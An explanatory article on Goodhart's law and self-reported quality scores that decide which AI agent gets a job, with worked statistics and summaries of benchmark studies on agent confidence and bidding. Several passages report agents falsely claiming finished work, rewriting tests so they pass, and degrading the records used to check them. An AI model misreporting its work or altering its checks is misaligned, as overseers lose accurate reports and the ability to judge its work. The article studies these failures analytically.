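# Goodhart's law and self-reported quality scores that decide who gets the work

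## How a self-reported score comes apart from quality

Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical measure tends to stop being a good measure once people use it to guide decisions. It began as a remark about monetary policy and is now a common idea in management, education and AI research. A school that benefits from high test results can raise them in ways that have little to do with learning. A video site that ranks clips by viewing time may end up promoting ones that hold viewers' attention but do nothing else for them.

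Self-reported scores are a special case of Goodhart's law. An AI agent (a program, now usually built around a language model, that carries out tasks on its own) may report how likely it is to succeed at a job. A freelancer describes her skill in an application, and a nursing home files figures about its own care. Someone else then uses this information to decide who gets the work, the contract or the patient. Once high scores bring in work, they can rise while quality stays the same or falls, through error as well as deceit.

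Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart. In the early 1970s central banks began to target the money supply, and each tended to choose the monetary aggregate that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Goodhart recalled in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the breakdown looked worst for the aggregates the banks had chosen as targets. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, he remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". He meant it as a throwaway line, based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The best-known version comes from *'Improving ratings'*, a paper on the auditing of British universities by the anthropologist Strathern (1997): "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

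### Ten agents and one job

Suppose ten agents want the same job. Each reports a score for the quality of the work it would deliver, and an allocator gives the job to the agent with the highest score. The allocator may be a person, a program or a market rule.

An agent's true quality is how good its work on the job would be. In many real systems, this is its probability of success. The self-report is the score the agent gives out. Since the allocator cannot see true quality before the work exists, it uses the self-report as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for true quality. Picking the highest of ten scores puts optimisation pressure on the proxy. Picking the highest of a hundred adds more, as does training agents to report high scores or letting them profit from doing so.

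Suppose that true quality is normally distributed across agents, with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 10. Each agent's report equals its true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10. Scores can exceed 100, which keeps the arithmetic simple. An allocator that picks at random from ten agents gets work of quality 70 on average. One that could see true quality would pick the best of the ten and get about 85. One that picks the highest self-report gets about 81, roughly seven-tenths of the possible gain. Rough but honest self-reports are therefore useful, and they are easy to collect, which partly explains why people keep building systems on them.

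### Calibration, discrimination and honest error

Many agents report a probability of success instead of a mark out of a hundred. These reports can be good or bad in two separate respects, calibration and discrimination. An agent is calibrated if its stated probabilities match its results, so that it succeeds at 80% of the tasks to which it gives an 80% chance. Discrimination is how well the score separates the tasks the agent will do well from those it will do badly.

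An agent can have good calibration without good discrimination, or the reverse. An agent that succeeds at 60% of its tasks and states 60% every time is perfectly calibrated, but it has no discrimination because it gives the same score to tasks it will complete and tasks it will fail. Suppose a rival with the same success rate states 90% before every task it will complete and 80% before every task it will fail. The rival is poorly calibrated, but its discrimination is perfect because anyone who knows what the two scores mean can predict the result. An allocator that compares the two agents' scores at face value will give the rival every task, including those it will fail. To choose between agents, an allocator therefore needs scores that mean the same thing for each agent, which good discrimination within each agent doesn't ensure.

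The Brier score, a common way to grade such forecasts, squares the difference between the stated probability and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower is better. The agent that always states 60% averages 0.24. Its rival averages 0.262, slightly worse, because its false 80% forecasts raise its score more than its good discrimination lowers it.

The Brier score also gives an agent a reason to be truthful. Let b be the probability the agent assigns to its success and p the probability it states. Its expected Brier score is b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p², which rearranges to (p − b)² + b(1 − b). Only the first term depends on what the agent states, and that term is smallest when p equals b. If the agent pays its Brier score as a fine, it does best on average by stating what it believes. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. The incentive to be truthful holds only while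 nothing else depends on the forecast. An agent that believes 60% and states 90% adds 0.09 to its expected fine, so overstating benefits it if the higher figure wins it a job worth more than that.

Computer-use agents, which operate a computer through its screen as a person would, illustrate the difference between calibration and discrimination. *CURA* (2026) compared two of them on the same 361 tasks. The stronger agent solved 290 tasks, or 80.3%. It reported success 331 times and never reported failure. Its reports of success were correct 80.7% of the time, so they carried almost no information beyond its overall success rate. The weaker agent solved only 31.3% of the tasks but reported failure 142 times, and its reports of success were correct 44.9% of the time. Its claims of success were less reliable than the stronger agent's but more informative about whether it had solved a particular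 task. A person deploying both agents could not have worked out these figures from the reports alone.

Those numbers could arise without any motive to mislead. Honest miscalibration is a wrong self-report made without such a motive, whereas inflation is a self-report above what the agent itself believes. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) examined agents that were under no instruction or pressure to lie. It also cites a survey by Tang and colleagues of 20,574 coding sessions, in which inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of the episodes of misaligned behaviour. False reports of finished work are evidently common even when no one tries to elicit them.

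Honest error and inflation need different remedies. An honest error is usually stable, so an allocator with a record of past results can measure it and subtract it. An agent that inflates its score can add ten more points if it learns that the allocator subtracts ten. A rough way to tell the two apart is to ask the same agent for a score when it won't affect who gets the job, and again when it will. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, propose a similar comparison, between behaviour with and without evaluation, to estimate how far an agent follows its evaluation instead of its principal's aims. However, training may have left an agent with a fixed habit of reporting high scores, which would appear in both conditions and look like honest error.

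### Luck at the top and broken relations at the extreme

Scott Garrabrant, an AI alignment researcher, sorted the ways a proxy fails under optimisation pressure into four kinds. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines each kind and gives a simple model of it. The paper uses the term "Goodhart effect" for any case in which optimisation collapses the statistical relation between a goal and its proxy.

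Regressional Goodhart is the mildest form. Selecting for a high proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal, so whoever reports the highest score is likely to be both good and lucky. In the example, quality and error each contribute 100 to the variance of the reports, so the standard deviation is about 14.1. The largest of ten draws from a normal distribution averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest of the ten reports averages 70 + 1.54 × 14.1, or about 92.

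To find the quality behind that report, the allocator needs the shrinkage formula. For an agent with report r, where μ is the mean quality and the two σ² terms are the variances of quality and of error, expected true quality is

μ + [σ²(quality) / (σ²(quality) + σ²(error))] × (r − μ).

Here the fraction in brackets is 100/200, so on average half of a report's distance above the mean of 70 is quality and half is luck. The winner reports about 92, which is 22 points above the mean, but its true quality is about 81. An allocator that takes the 92 at face value overestimates the winner's quality by about 11 points on average, even though nobody lied and the ten agents' errors average out to zero.

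The overstatement grows with the number of candidates. With a hundred agents, the winning report averages 105 and the winner's quality averages 88, a gap of almost 18 points. Akhbari (2026), in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, calls this the overfitting tax: the more candidates a search ranks by an imperfect score, the more likely the score is to overstate the quality of the top one. Manheim and Garrabrant say that the regressional effect "cannot be avoided" with any inexact measure.

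An allocator can still correct for errors in self-reported scores. When all agents have errors of the same size, shrinkage changes the estimates but not their order, so the agent with the highest report remains the best choice. The order can change when some agents judge themselves less accurately than others. Suppose one agent reports 95 and its error has a standard deviation of 20. Its shrinkage factor is 100/500, so its expected quality is 75. Another agent reports 85, but its error has a standard deviation of only 5. Its factor is 100/125 and its expected quality is 82, so it should get the job. The allocator needs a record of each agent's past reports and results to estimate the size of its errors.

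A regressional effect is recognizable by its regular pattern. Agents who report higher scores still deliver better work, but they fall short of their scores in proportion to how far those scores are above average.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when the relation between a proxy and the quality it stands for fails at extreme values of the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways this can happen. The relation may have been only an approximation, good in the middle of the range and poor at the ends. Or a different process may take over beyond some point, as when a wind gauge reads too low once the wind exceeds what the instrument can withstand. *New paper*, an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives an example from basketball. Taller people tend to be better at the game, but the tallest man on record, at 2.72 metres, owed his height to a pituitary disorder and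 needed leg braces to walk.

A broken self-test would have the same effect on self-reports. Suppose each agent scores itself by testing its own work, and one agent in fifty has a faulty test that returns a higher score than any sound test ever gives, regardless of the work's quality. None of these agents is lying. Most small pools contain no faulty agent, so the fault usually does no harm in them. A larger pool probably contains one, and a faulty agent always wins when present, so the winner's quality is then that of an agent picked at random.

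| Agents competing | Winning report, all tests sound | Winner's true quality, all tests sound | Winner's true quality, one test in fifty broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 10 | 92 | 81 | 79 |
| 100 | 105 | 88 | 72 |
| 1,000 | 116 | 93 | 70 |

A bigger pool always helps when the tests are sound, but when a few are broken it helps at first and then does harm, until the contest selects no better than a lottery. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proved a general result of this form. Suppose the proxy is quality plus an independent error with a heavy tail, which means that very large errors are rare but far more common than under the normal distribution. If the tail of quality is sufficiently lighter, the expected quality of the options whose proxy score exceeds a threshold falls back to the overall average as the threshold rises.

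An allocator can spot an extremal effect by plotting results against self-reported scores. If the effect is present, results rise with scores through the middle of the range, then level off or fall at the top. Another sign is that results get worse when the allocator considers more candidates and changes nothing else.

### Moving the score, and gaming the rule

Causal Goodhart occurs when the allocator acts to change scores, rather than only selecting among existing ones as in the regressional and extremal cases. If the proxy correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it, raising the proxy doesn't improve the goal. For example, basketball skill correlates with height, but practising basketball doesn't make people taller.

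Suppose the allocator notices that good agents report high scores and therefore instructs every agent to be confident. The instruction raises reports by 10 points on average, but the increase varies between agents with a standard deviation of 10 and is unrelated to quality. The winning report rises from 92 to about 107, while the winner's quality falls from 81 to about 79 because the uneven increases add a new source of error to the ranking. If every report had risen by exactly 10 points, the scores would have been less accurate, but the ranking and the winner would have stayed the same.

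Manheim and Garrabrant list three places where the allocator (which they call the regulator) can intervene. It can set the measure directly, as when a teacher changes the marks. It can act on a link in the chain between goal and measure. If an agent scores its work by running tests on it, the tests are such a link, and rewriting them so that they pass raises the score without changing the work. It can also act on a cause that the goal and the measure share, which may have a good outcome. For example, giving every agent the same better language model may raise the quality of all of them. But if the differences in quality then narrow from a standard deviation of 10 to one of 3 while the errors stay the same, the score becomes nearly useless for choosing between agents. Picking the highest report out of ten then gains only 1.3 points over a random pick, down from 11.

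The sign of a causal effect is that self-reported scores rise at a known moment, such as after a new instruction, round of training or test, but results do not improve.

Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with its own goals. An allocator that rewards a high proxy gives that party a reason to raise the proxy for its own ends. MIRI gives an example of self-reporting, in which aspiring professional basketball players may lie about their height.

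Now suppose an eleventh agent joins the ten, with a true quality of 60, and always reports 99. Each honest report has a 98% chance of being below 99, so all ten are below it about 82% of the time, and the newcomer gets the job. In the other 18% of cases, an honest agent wins with a higher report, and its quality averages about 87. The average quality of the chosen agent is therefore 0.82 × 60 + 0.18 × 87, or about 65, down from 81 before the newcomer arrived. The allocator would do better to ignore the scores and pick one of the original ten at random, for an average quality of 70.

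Shrinkage doesn't protect against exaggerated reports. The formula turns a report of 99 into an estimate of 84.5, but it still ranks the eleventh agent above every agent that reported less, because it treats errors as unrelated to who gains from them. Each honest agent's chance of getting the job falls from one in ten to less than one in fifty, which gives it a strong reason to start exaggerating.

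Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two adversarial situations. In adversarial misalignment, the agent already has its own goal and knows which measure the regulator will use. In their simple model, the measure equals the regulator's goal plus an error, and the agent favours states in which both the error and its own goal are large. When the regulator selects for a high measure, it therefore also selects for the error and the agent's goal. In the cobra effect, the regulator creates the agent's motive by rewarding high scores on the measure. The name comes from a story, which may not be true, that a British bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed them. An agent that exaggerates its quality scores because high scores bring in work is an example of the cobra effect.

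Adversarial errors are concentrated among the agents that benefit from them, and they appear or grow once the allocation rule becomes known. They should shrink when an agent's report no longer affects its chances of getting the work. An allocator that keeps records will notice after a few jobs that one agent delivers 39 points less than it promised, unless the agent can return under a new name.

### Disputes over the four kinds

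*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a forum post responding to Garrabrant's original list, argued that regressional Goodhart is not Goodhart's law. If taller players are better on average all the way up the range, then height is as good a measure at the top as in the middle. It was always imperfect, and selecting on it has not made it worse. The post suggested reserving the term “Goodhart's law” for failures beyond the error that an imperfect correlation already produces.

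Goodhart's account ties the law to the Lucas critique in economics, which holds that people change their behaviour when the authorities change the rules, because they now have a reason to meet the target. This is close to the adversarial kind of Goodhart's law and far from the kind in which a high score is due to luck. Manheim and Garrabrant concede in a footnote that their categories do not match what the laws' originators discussed.

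The strongest reply comes from El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024). In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, they used the regressional model, in which the measure is the goal plus independent error, and studied the correlation between measure and goal among the options with the highest measure. With normal errors, the correlation goes to zero very slowly as the selection narrows, which they call a very weak Goodhart's law. In the ten-agent example, the correlation between report and quality is 0.71 over all agents and about 0.38 within the top tenth of reports. Reports are considerably less informative within that group, but the agents with the highest reports still have the highest expected quality.

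Thicker tails change the result. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's cases, with a bounded goal and an exponentially distributed error, further selection stops improving the goal beyond a certain point. When the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the correlation between measure and goal turns negative at the top, and further selection does harm. Their rule of thumb for such errors is that with a correlation of 0.9 between measure and goal, an allocator should not select more narrowly than the top 49%. By the same rule, picking one agent out of ten would require a correlation of about 0.995, which few self-reports are likely to reach. They also found that selection can do much more harm when the size of the error depends on the goal, for instance when the poorest options have the largest errors. That seems a realistic worry for agents that judge their own work. *The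 Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) extends the analysis beyond independent errors.

Whether the regressional effect counts as Goodhart's law depends on the tails of the error distribution, which an allocator rarely knows in advance, and on how the allocator uses the score. Normally distributed regressional error is harmless if the allocator uses the score only to choose who gets the work, but an overstatement of 11 points is a problem if it also uses the score to set a price, make a promise to a customer or decide how closely to check the work.

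The forum post also complained that "adversarial" covers too much, since it would include a liar, a bounty hunter and a machine that tampers with its own reward signal. Manheim replied in the comments that he and Garrabrant had admitted in their paper that this category was less clear than the others. He added that every failure involving several agents is really one of the single-agent failures, brought about by misaligned goals or poor coordination. The eleventh agent partly supports his view, because it gives the allocator an extreme score, at which the usual relation between score and quality no longer holds. But his reply doesn't help an allocator choose a remedy, because a faulty test has to be fixed, whereas a liar has to be given a different incentive.

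The post also proposed a finer subtype, corrupted information, for cases in which the agent has so much influence over the reporting that deceiving the principal is easier than doing the job. Wang and Huang instead distinguish a Goodhart regime, in which the agent games a fixed evaluation, from a Campbell regime, in which it degrades the evaluation itself. They conjecture, with a partial formal argument, that agents move from the first to the second beyond some threshold of capability. On this view, an agent that overstates its score is still in the Goodhart regime, while one that alters the records the allocator would later use to check the score is in the Campbell regime.

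The post also objected that the list defines some kinds by statistics and another by the presence of agents, though its author had largely accepted this by the time of writing. Because the definitions are mixed, the kinds overlap, and Manheim and Garrabrant say that they often occur together. For example, a newcomer exploits the rule by reporting a score of 99, and when an honest agent beats the newcomer, that agent has generally had unusual luck.

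### Why a self-report is a weak proxy

An agent can raise its self-reported quality score by outputting a higher number, without changing the work. Most measures that people turn into targets are harder to raise. A pupil who wants a higher mark has to study, or cheat and risk being caught, and a firm that wants to report higher profits has to get the figures past an accountant.

Goodhart himself has helped work out what happens when a score is easy to inflate. In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) study a formula that predicts an outcome from facts about a person, such as a credit score, when people can alter those facts at a cost. Suppose raising an input by a points costs the person (c/2)a², and each point raises the prediction by β. The person's net gain, βa − (c/2)a², is largest when a equals β/c. The prediction is then too high by β²/c, which they call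 Goodhart bias. This bias doubles whenever c halves and grows without limit as c approaches zero.

The ten agents fit this model closely. The allocator's shrinkage formula gives each reported point a weight of one half, so β is 0.5. If c is 0.1, an agent that values each point of the estimate at one unit adds 5 points to its report, and the allocator overestimates its quality by 2.5 points. If c is 0.01, the agent adds 50 points and the overestimate is 25 points. The eleventh agent could have reported 110 instead of 99 without any penalty. It would then have won about 98% of the time, and the average quality of the chosen agent would have dropped to about 61.

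Hennessy and Goodhart also offer a remedy. The person who designs the formula can work out how much everyone will exaggerate and subtract that amount in advance. Predictions become accurate again, although everyone still spends effort exaggerating and gains nothing from it. This works because everyone in their model faces the same known costs and so exaggerates equally. They cite earlier work by Frankel and Kartik in which people differ and the bias cannot be removed completely. For an allocator, the problem is that agents exaggerate by different amounts. If all eleven agents added 30 points, the ranking would stay the same. If only one does, or if honest agents compete with agents whose developers have tuned them to sound confident, subtracting the same amount from every score cannot restore the correct ranking.

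The allocator therefore has to deter agents from reporting scores they cannot live up to, or else find evidence that an agent can produce only by doing the work. A fine for missed promises is one deterrent, and a record that follows the agent from job to job is another. An audit provides the evidence by checking the true result without relying on the agent's word.

In *EAIR*, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) simulated a company in which language-model agents assigned a contract to a reviewer based on the candidates' claims and bids. One reviewer had access to the company policies needed to spot a flaw in the contract. Across ten models, the workflow sent the contract to a different reviewer in 149 of 240 runs (62.1%). The rate ranged from 16.7% for the best model to 91.7% for the worst, and the flaw was detected less often. The researchers also measured the self-rating gap, which is the difference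 between each candidate's rating of itself and its score when it reviewed the contract alone.

Exaggerated confidence was probably not the only cause of the misrouting. Of the changes the researchers tested, removing time pressure reduced it most. In one run they examined closely, the legal reviewer had honestly estimated that the job would take longer than the 12-hour limit, so the coordinator gave it to a general analyst, who did no real review and recommended signing. To fix the problem, the researchers left the bidding unchanged but changed the approval step so that nobody could sign without evidence from a review that covered every important topic in that particular contract. In 20 new runs, no defective contract was signed, and all 20 were escalated for a human or senior decision.

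## Coding agents that bid on their own chance of success

Programs have bid for work since about 1980, when the computer scientist Reid Smith published the contract net protocol. Under it, one program announces a task, other programs submit bids describing how well suited they are to it, and the first awards the task to the best bidder. Smith designed the protocol for machines that shared a goal, so bids could be wrong, but no machine gained by exaggerating. Later systems added prices and worked when each program could state its own costs and limits accurately.

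People who run AI agents now face a similar allocation problem, since several language models can attempt the same job at different costs and with different chances of success. *MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) tested whether models can predict their own success well enough to bid for software tasks.

A simple example with two agents shows what a market could gain. Suppose a finished task is worth $10. A cheap agent costs $1 per attempt and can do half of all tasks. A strong agent costs $3 and can do 80%, and whether one agent can do a task is independent of whether the other can. Always hiring the strong agent yields an average of $5 per task (0.8 × 10 − 3). Always hiring the cheap one yields $4 (0.5 × 10 − 1), and running both on every task yields $5 (0.9 × 10 − 4). Suppose instead that each agent knows before bidding whether it can do the task. The cheap agent takes every task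 it can do, the strong agent takes those that only it can do, and nobody spends money on the rest. The average rises to $7.30 (0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 7).

The extra $2.30 comes entirely from what the agents know about the particular task. If they know only their average success rates, the market adds nothing, because the allocator could look those up. Fradkin and Krishnan argue that self-reports can help even when the allocator can study a handful of well-known models directly, because a report needs to contain only some information that the allocator lacks. They say that nobody can fully predict from a model's design how it will do on a given task, and that an agent also includes tools, instructions and data that its operator may not share.

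### A forecast before each attempt

MarketBench uses 93 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real issues from about a dozen open-source Python projects. Each task comes with tests that the corrected code must pass. Before any attempt, each of six models received the issue and the commands for running the tests. It then output two estimates, the probability that it could complete the task correctly in one attempt and the number of tokens (word fragments that models process and providers charge for) it would use.

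The prompt did not mention bids, prices or rivals. Fradkin and Krishnan calculated the bids afterwards from the models' answers, so no model had been told that a high number would win it the work. Newer models have since replaced all six.

| Model | Average stated probability | Tasks passed | Simulated auctions won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 84.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 28.2% |
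| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 29.3% |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 5.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 21.6% |

Each simulated auction had only one bidder, which is why the win rates add up to more than 100%. The simulation drew a reserve price, the most the buyer would pay, at random between $0 and $1, and the model got the task if its bid was below that price. Gemini met the buyer's price far more often than GPT-5.2 did, but it did not take any tasks from GPT-5.2.

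### The same pass rate, very different bids

Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5.2 each passed 75 of the 93 tasks. Allocation based on true quality would have favored neither on average, but one won about sixteen times as many auctions as the other.

The bid formula explains most of this difference. Let p be the model's stated probability of success and c its expected token cost. A model that wins the task pays c whatever happens, receives the price if it succeeds and pays a $2 penalty if it fails. A price of b lets it break even when pb = c + 2(1 − p), so its bid is

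b = [c + 2(1 − p)] / p.

If the token cost is 5 cents, the bids at the two models' average stated probabilities and at their actual pass rate are as follows.

| | Stated probability | Bid | Chance that the reserve price is higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | $0.21 | 79% |
| A model that states the true rate | 80.6% | $0.54 | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | $1.24 | 0% |

Around a stated 80% probability of success, each extra percentage point lowers the bid by about 3 cents. Bids are this sensitive to confidence because the penalty for failure is at least twice the price for success.

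The results for the average forecasts differ slightly from the simulated win rates of 84.6% and 5.4% because the simulation calculated a separate bid for each task. GPT-5.2 could win only when it stated a chance of success above about 68%, which it evidently did on some tasks. Gemini forecast only 1,801 tokens per task, so its estimated cost was probably well under 5 cents. With a token cost of zero, its bid would be 15 cents and its chance of winning 85%. It actually used 55,969 tokens per task, but token costs matter much less here than the penalty.

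Overconfidence does not benefit the bidder under these rules. The winner receives the reserve price instead of its own bid, so an accurate bid is the most profitable. With a 5-cent token cost and an 80.6% chance of success, a model earns on average about 8 cents per auction if it bids $0.54, about 4 cents if it bids $0.21, and nothing if it bids $1.24.

Fradkin and Krishnan nevertheless report a profit of $0.303 per task for Gemini, the highest of the six. That is hard to reconcile with the penalty for failure. If Gemini failed 19.4% of the tasks it won, penalties would cost it about 39 cents per attempt and successes would bring in about 47 cents, leaving about 8 cents before token costs. The win rates do not depend on the profit calculation.

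### How much the models knew about each task

The errors look like honest miscalibration. The models had no stated reason to exaggerate, and three of the six greatly underestimated their chance of success.

Some of the GPT models' apparent underconfidence may also come from how the benchmark measured success. The prompt asked about "one attempt", but the models could then run the tests, read the results and revise their code. A forecast for a single patch written without these aids should be lower. In a weaker environment that lacked them, GPT-5.2 solved only 24 of 50 tasks (48%) even with two tries at each, so a forecast of 63% would have been too high there.

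Passing the tests is itself a proxy for good code. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* describes a study by the research organisation METR in which four project maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches for a related benchmark. Adjusted for how often maintainers reject human patches too, their acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the patches' test pass rate. If a similar gap applied to MarketBench, 63% would be a fairly good estimate of GPT-5.2's chance of satisfying a maintainer, and Gemini's 93% would be even further off.

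Poor calibration would matter less if a model's forecasts still separated the tasks it could do from those it could not. The Brier scores give little sign of this for Gemini and GPT-5.2, since neither model gained any overall accuracy by varying its forecasts from task to task. Gemini's score works out at about 0.174, while a model that passes 80.6% of tasks and forecasts 92.9% every time would score 0.171. GPT-5.2's score was almost exactly the 0.187 that a constant forecast of 63.2% would get.

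Claude Opus 4.5 did somewhat better, scoring about 0.147 against 0.158 for a constant forecast at its average. GPT-5-mini did worse than a constant forecast. Its confidence seems to have varied a lot for poor reasons, which would also explain why it won four times as many auctions as GPT-5.2 despite a slightly lower average forecast.

### Live bidding and a central router

Fradkin and Krishnan also let the six models compete directly for 50 of the tasks. Each model submitted an asking price and a probability of success, and the system gave the task to the bidder with the highest value of

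p × (90 − asking price) − (1 − p) × penalty − expected cost,

where 90 is the value of a finished task in internal credits. If the first model failed, a different one got a second try.

The penalty in this formula grows with the stated probability, in proportion to 0.5 + p, so an overconfident model loses more when it fails. But the formula multiplies the penalty by the model's own estimate of its chance of failure. Above a stated probability of 25%, that estimate shrinks faster than the penalty grows, so claiming a higher probability always raises the score. At Gemini's average forecast from the first experiment, the expected penalty in the score is about a quarter of what it is at GPT-5.2's.

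The market solved 29 of the 50 tasks. GPT-5.2 working alone in the same environment solved 24, but the market also had five more models to draw on. To isolate the effect of bidding, Fradkin and Krishnan replaced the auction with a central router, a single call to GPT-5.2-pro that assigned the work after reading the task descriptions and some information about each model, including cost estimates and summaries of its reputation. With the router, the models solved 27 tasks. When the market was rerun under matching conditions, they solved 23.

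Fradkin and Krishnan attribute the market's drop mainly to Gemini, which bid aggressively, won more of the work and performed poorly on it. In this market, an overconfident bidder takes tasks from models that might do them better, which could not happen in the single-bidder auctions.

The pass counts alone are not enough to establish this explanation. The two market runs used nominally the same set-up but differed by six tasks, more than the four-task gap between the router and the second run. The router's 27 lies between them. The first comparison, between the market and GPT-5.2 alone, was also noisy. Their outcomes differed on 17 tasks, with the market solving 11 and GPT-5.2 solving the other 6. If each of the 17 had been a coin toss, a difference of about four tasks in either direction would be typical, and Fradkin and Krishnan report a p-value of 0.3. In a blog post about the project,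 *Agent, Know Thyself! (and bid accordingly)*, Krishnan and Fradkin conclude that the central planner beat the market, which goes too far because the experiment found no reliable difference between them.

The working environment had a much larger effect than the allocation method. GPT-5.2 solved 37 of the same 50 tasks in the stronger environment used for the first experiment, 13 more than in the weaker one.

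### Giving each agent a track record

In a follow-up to the forecasting experiment, Fradkin and Krishnan put a short history card at the top of each model's prompt. It gave the model's pass rate on the other tasks, its average stated probability, how over- or underconfident it had been, and its usual error in estimating tokens. When there were enough tasks from the same software project, the card also gave the model's record on that project. They told the model to start from this history and adjust for the current task.

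With the card, the six models' average stated probability rose from 72.7% to 80.6%, close to their actual pass rate of 79.0%, and their average Brier score improved from 0.184 to 0.169. But their forecasts were still slightly less accurate than predicting the overall pass rate for every task. The auctions hardly changed. Some of the work moved from Gemini to the OpenAI models, and average profit fell from $0.085 to $0.082 per task. The card corrected the models' general level of confidence but did little to help them predict which tasks they would fail.

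The live market solved 28 tasks with a stricter version of the card, five more than in the rerun and one fewer than in the original run. Each model was instructed to start from its past pass rate minus any past overconfidence. For Gemini, that starting point is about 68%, well below its true rate on the benchmark, so the rule handicaps overconfident models as well as correcting them.

A history card leaves the correction to the agent, which may ignore it. The allocator can instead adjust the scores after the agents report them. In *Agora*, Zhou, Leonardis and Feng (2026) built an auction that does this for reasoning problems. The system divides a problem into steps and asks each model how confident it is, from 0 to 1, that it can do a given step. It then uses results from similar tasks with known answers to convert this number into an estimated probability of success. The step goes to the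 model with the best balance of estimated success and cost.

Zhou and colleagues ran the auction with and without this correction and compared both versions with a single model.

| Benchmark | Single model | Auction on raw confidence | Auction on corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 89.5% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| MMLU-Pro (questions from many subjects) | 68.1% | 67.5% | 71.9% |
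| SciCode (scientific programming) | 44.2% | 42.3% | 44.4% |
| SPIQA (questions about scientific papers) | 48.2% | 46.9% | 56.9% |
| MathVision (mathematics with images) | 53.3% | 49.3% | 55.3% |

On four of the five benchmarks, the auction based on raw confidence did worse than one model doing everything. With the correction, the auction beat the single model on all four, though some of the gains are weaker than they look. AIME has only 30 problems, so the correction added about one right answer there. On MMLU-Pro, 1.9 points of the improvement over the single model came from dividing the problems into steps. Another 1.2 points came from updating the correction with the true answers during the test, which an allocator can do only if it has a way to check the work.

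The SPIQA result is more convincing, because the benchmark supplies its own steps and the two competing models had different strengths. Grok found the right material 85.4% of the time and Qwen 67.3%, but Qwen more often produced a high-quality answer. The auction sent 81.1% of the retrieval steps to Grok and gave Qwen about a third of the reasoning steps, mostly the harder ones. On SciCode, the correction recovered what the raw auction had lost but gained almost nothing over the single model. Zhou and colleagues suggest this is because they had fitted the correction to competitive programming instead of scientific code.

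### When routing by confidence beats the best agent

Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts*, derived a condition for when a group of agents does better than its best member. They measure each agent's risk on a question by its expected Brier score, given what all the agents believe. The group beats the agent with the lowest average risk if

specialisation gain + diversity > routing regret.

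The specialisation gain is how much the risk would fall if the best agent for each question replaced the best agent overall. Routing regret is how much the group loses by giving weight to agents other than the best one for the question. Diversity is the benefit of averaging different opinions, and it is zero when a single agent does all the work, as in an auction with one winner. In that case, the group beats the best agent overall only if the regret is smaller than the specialisation gain.

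The same reasoning applies to pass rates in MarketBench. In the stronger environment, the best single model, GPT-5.2, solved 37 of the 50 tasks, and an allocator that always picked a model that would succeed could have solved 42. The gain from specialisation is therefore at most five tasks, and an auction that sends five solvable tasks to the wrong model does no better than giving every task to GPT-5.2. Even five may be an overestimate, since picking whichever model passed benefits from lucky runs as well as real differences in ability.

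Routing can tolerate far more error when the agents have very different skills. Suppose two agents take a multiple-choice test with ten options per question, and each knows the answers to a different half of the questions. Each agent gives 90% to the right answer on the questions it knows and 10% to every option on the rest. Under the formulas in Bause and colleagues' paper, an allocator that picks one agent per question does better than always using the same agent if it picks the expert more than half the time. To do better than averaging the two agents' beliefs, it must pick the expert more than 70% of the time. Choosing by confidence works well only if the agent that knows the answer is usually the more confident one.

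Confident agents can prevail even without an auction. Bause and colleagues had groups of five language-model agents discuss multiple-choice questions over five rounds. The agents usually reached a consensus, and a few of them dominated it. Measures such as an agent's initial confidence and agreement with the others identified the most influential agent about 90% of the time. Competent agents also tended to have more influence, but confident agents were more stubborn whether or not they were right.

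### Harder tasks and newer models

A correction learned from past results works only while the error stays the same. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from the same generation as those in MarketBench on 100 harder programming tasks, which typically required changes to several files. After a coding agent produced a patch, another agent built on the same model reviewed it and estimated the probability that it was correct.

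| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate after the attempt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% |

The comparison with MarketBench is rough, because the prompts differ and GPT-5.2-Codex is a coding version of GPT-5.2. But GPT-5.2's forecasts were 17 points too low on the easier tasks, and the coding version's were 38 points too high on the harder ones. An allocator that had learned from the easier tasks to add 17 points would have made the forecasts on the harder tasks worse. Success rates fell sharply with difficulty, while stated confidence fell much less. A record of past results is therefore most useful when it covers tasks of the same difficulty as well as the same type.

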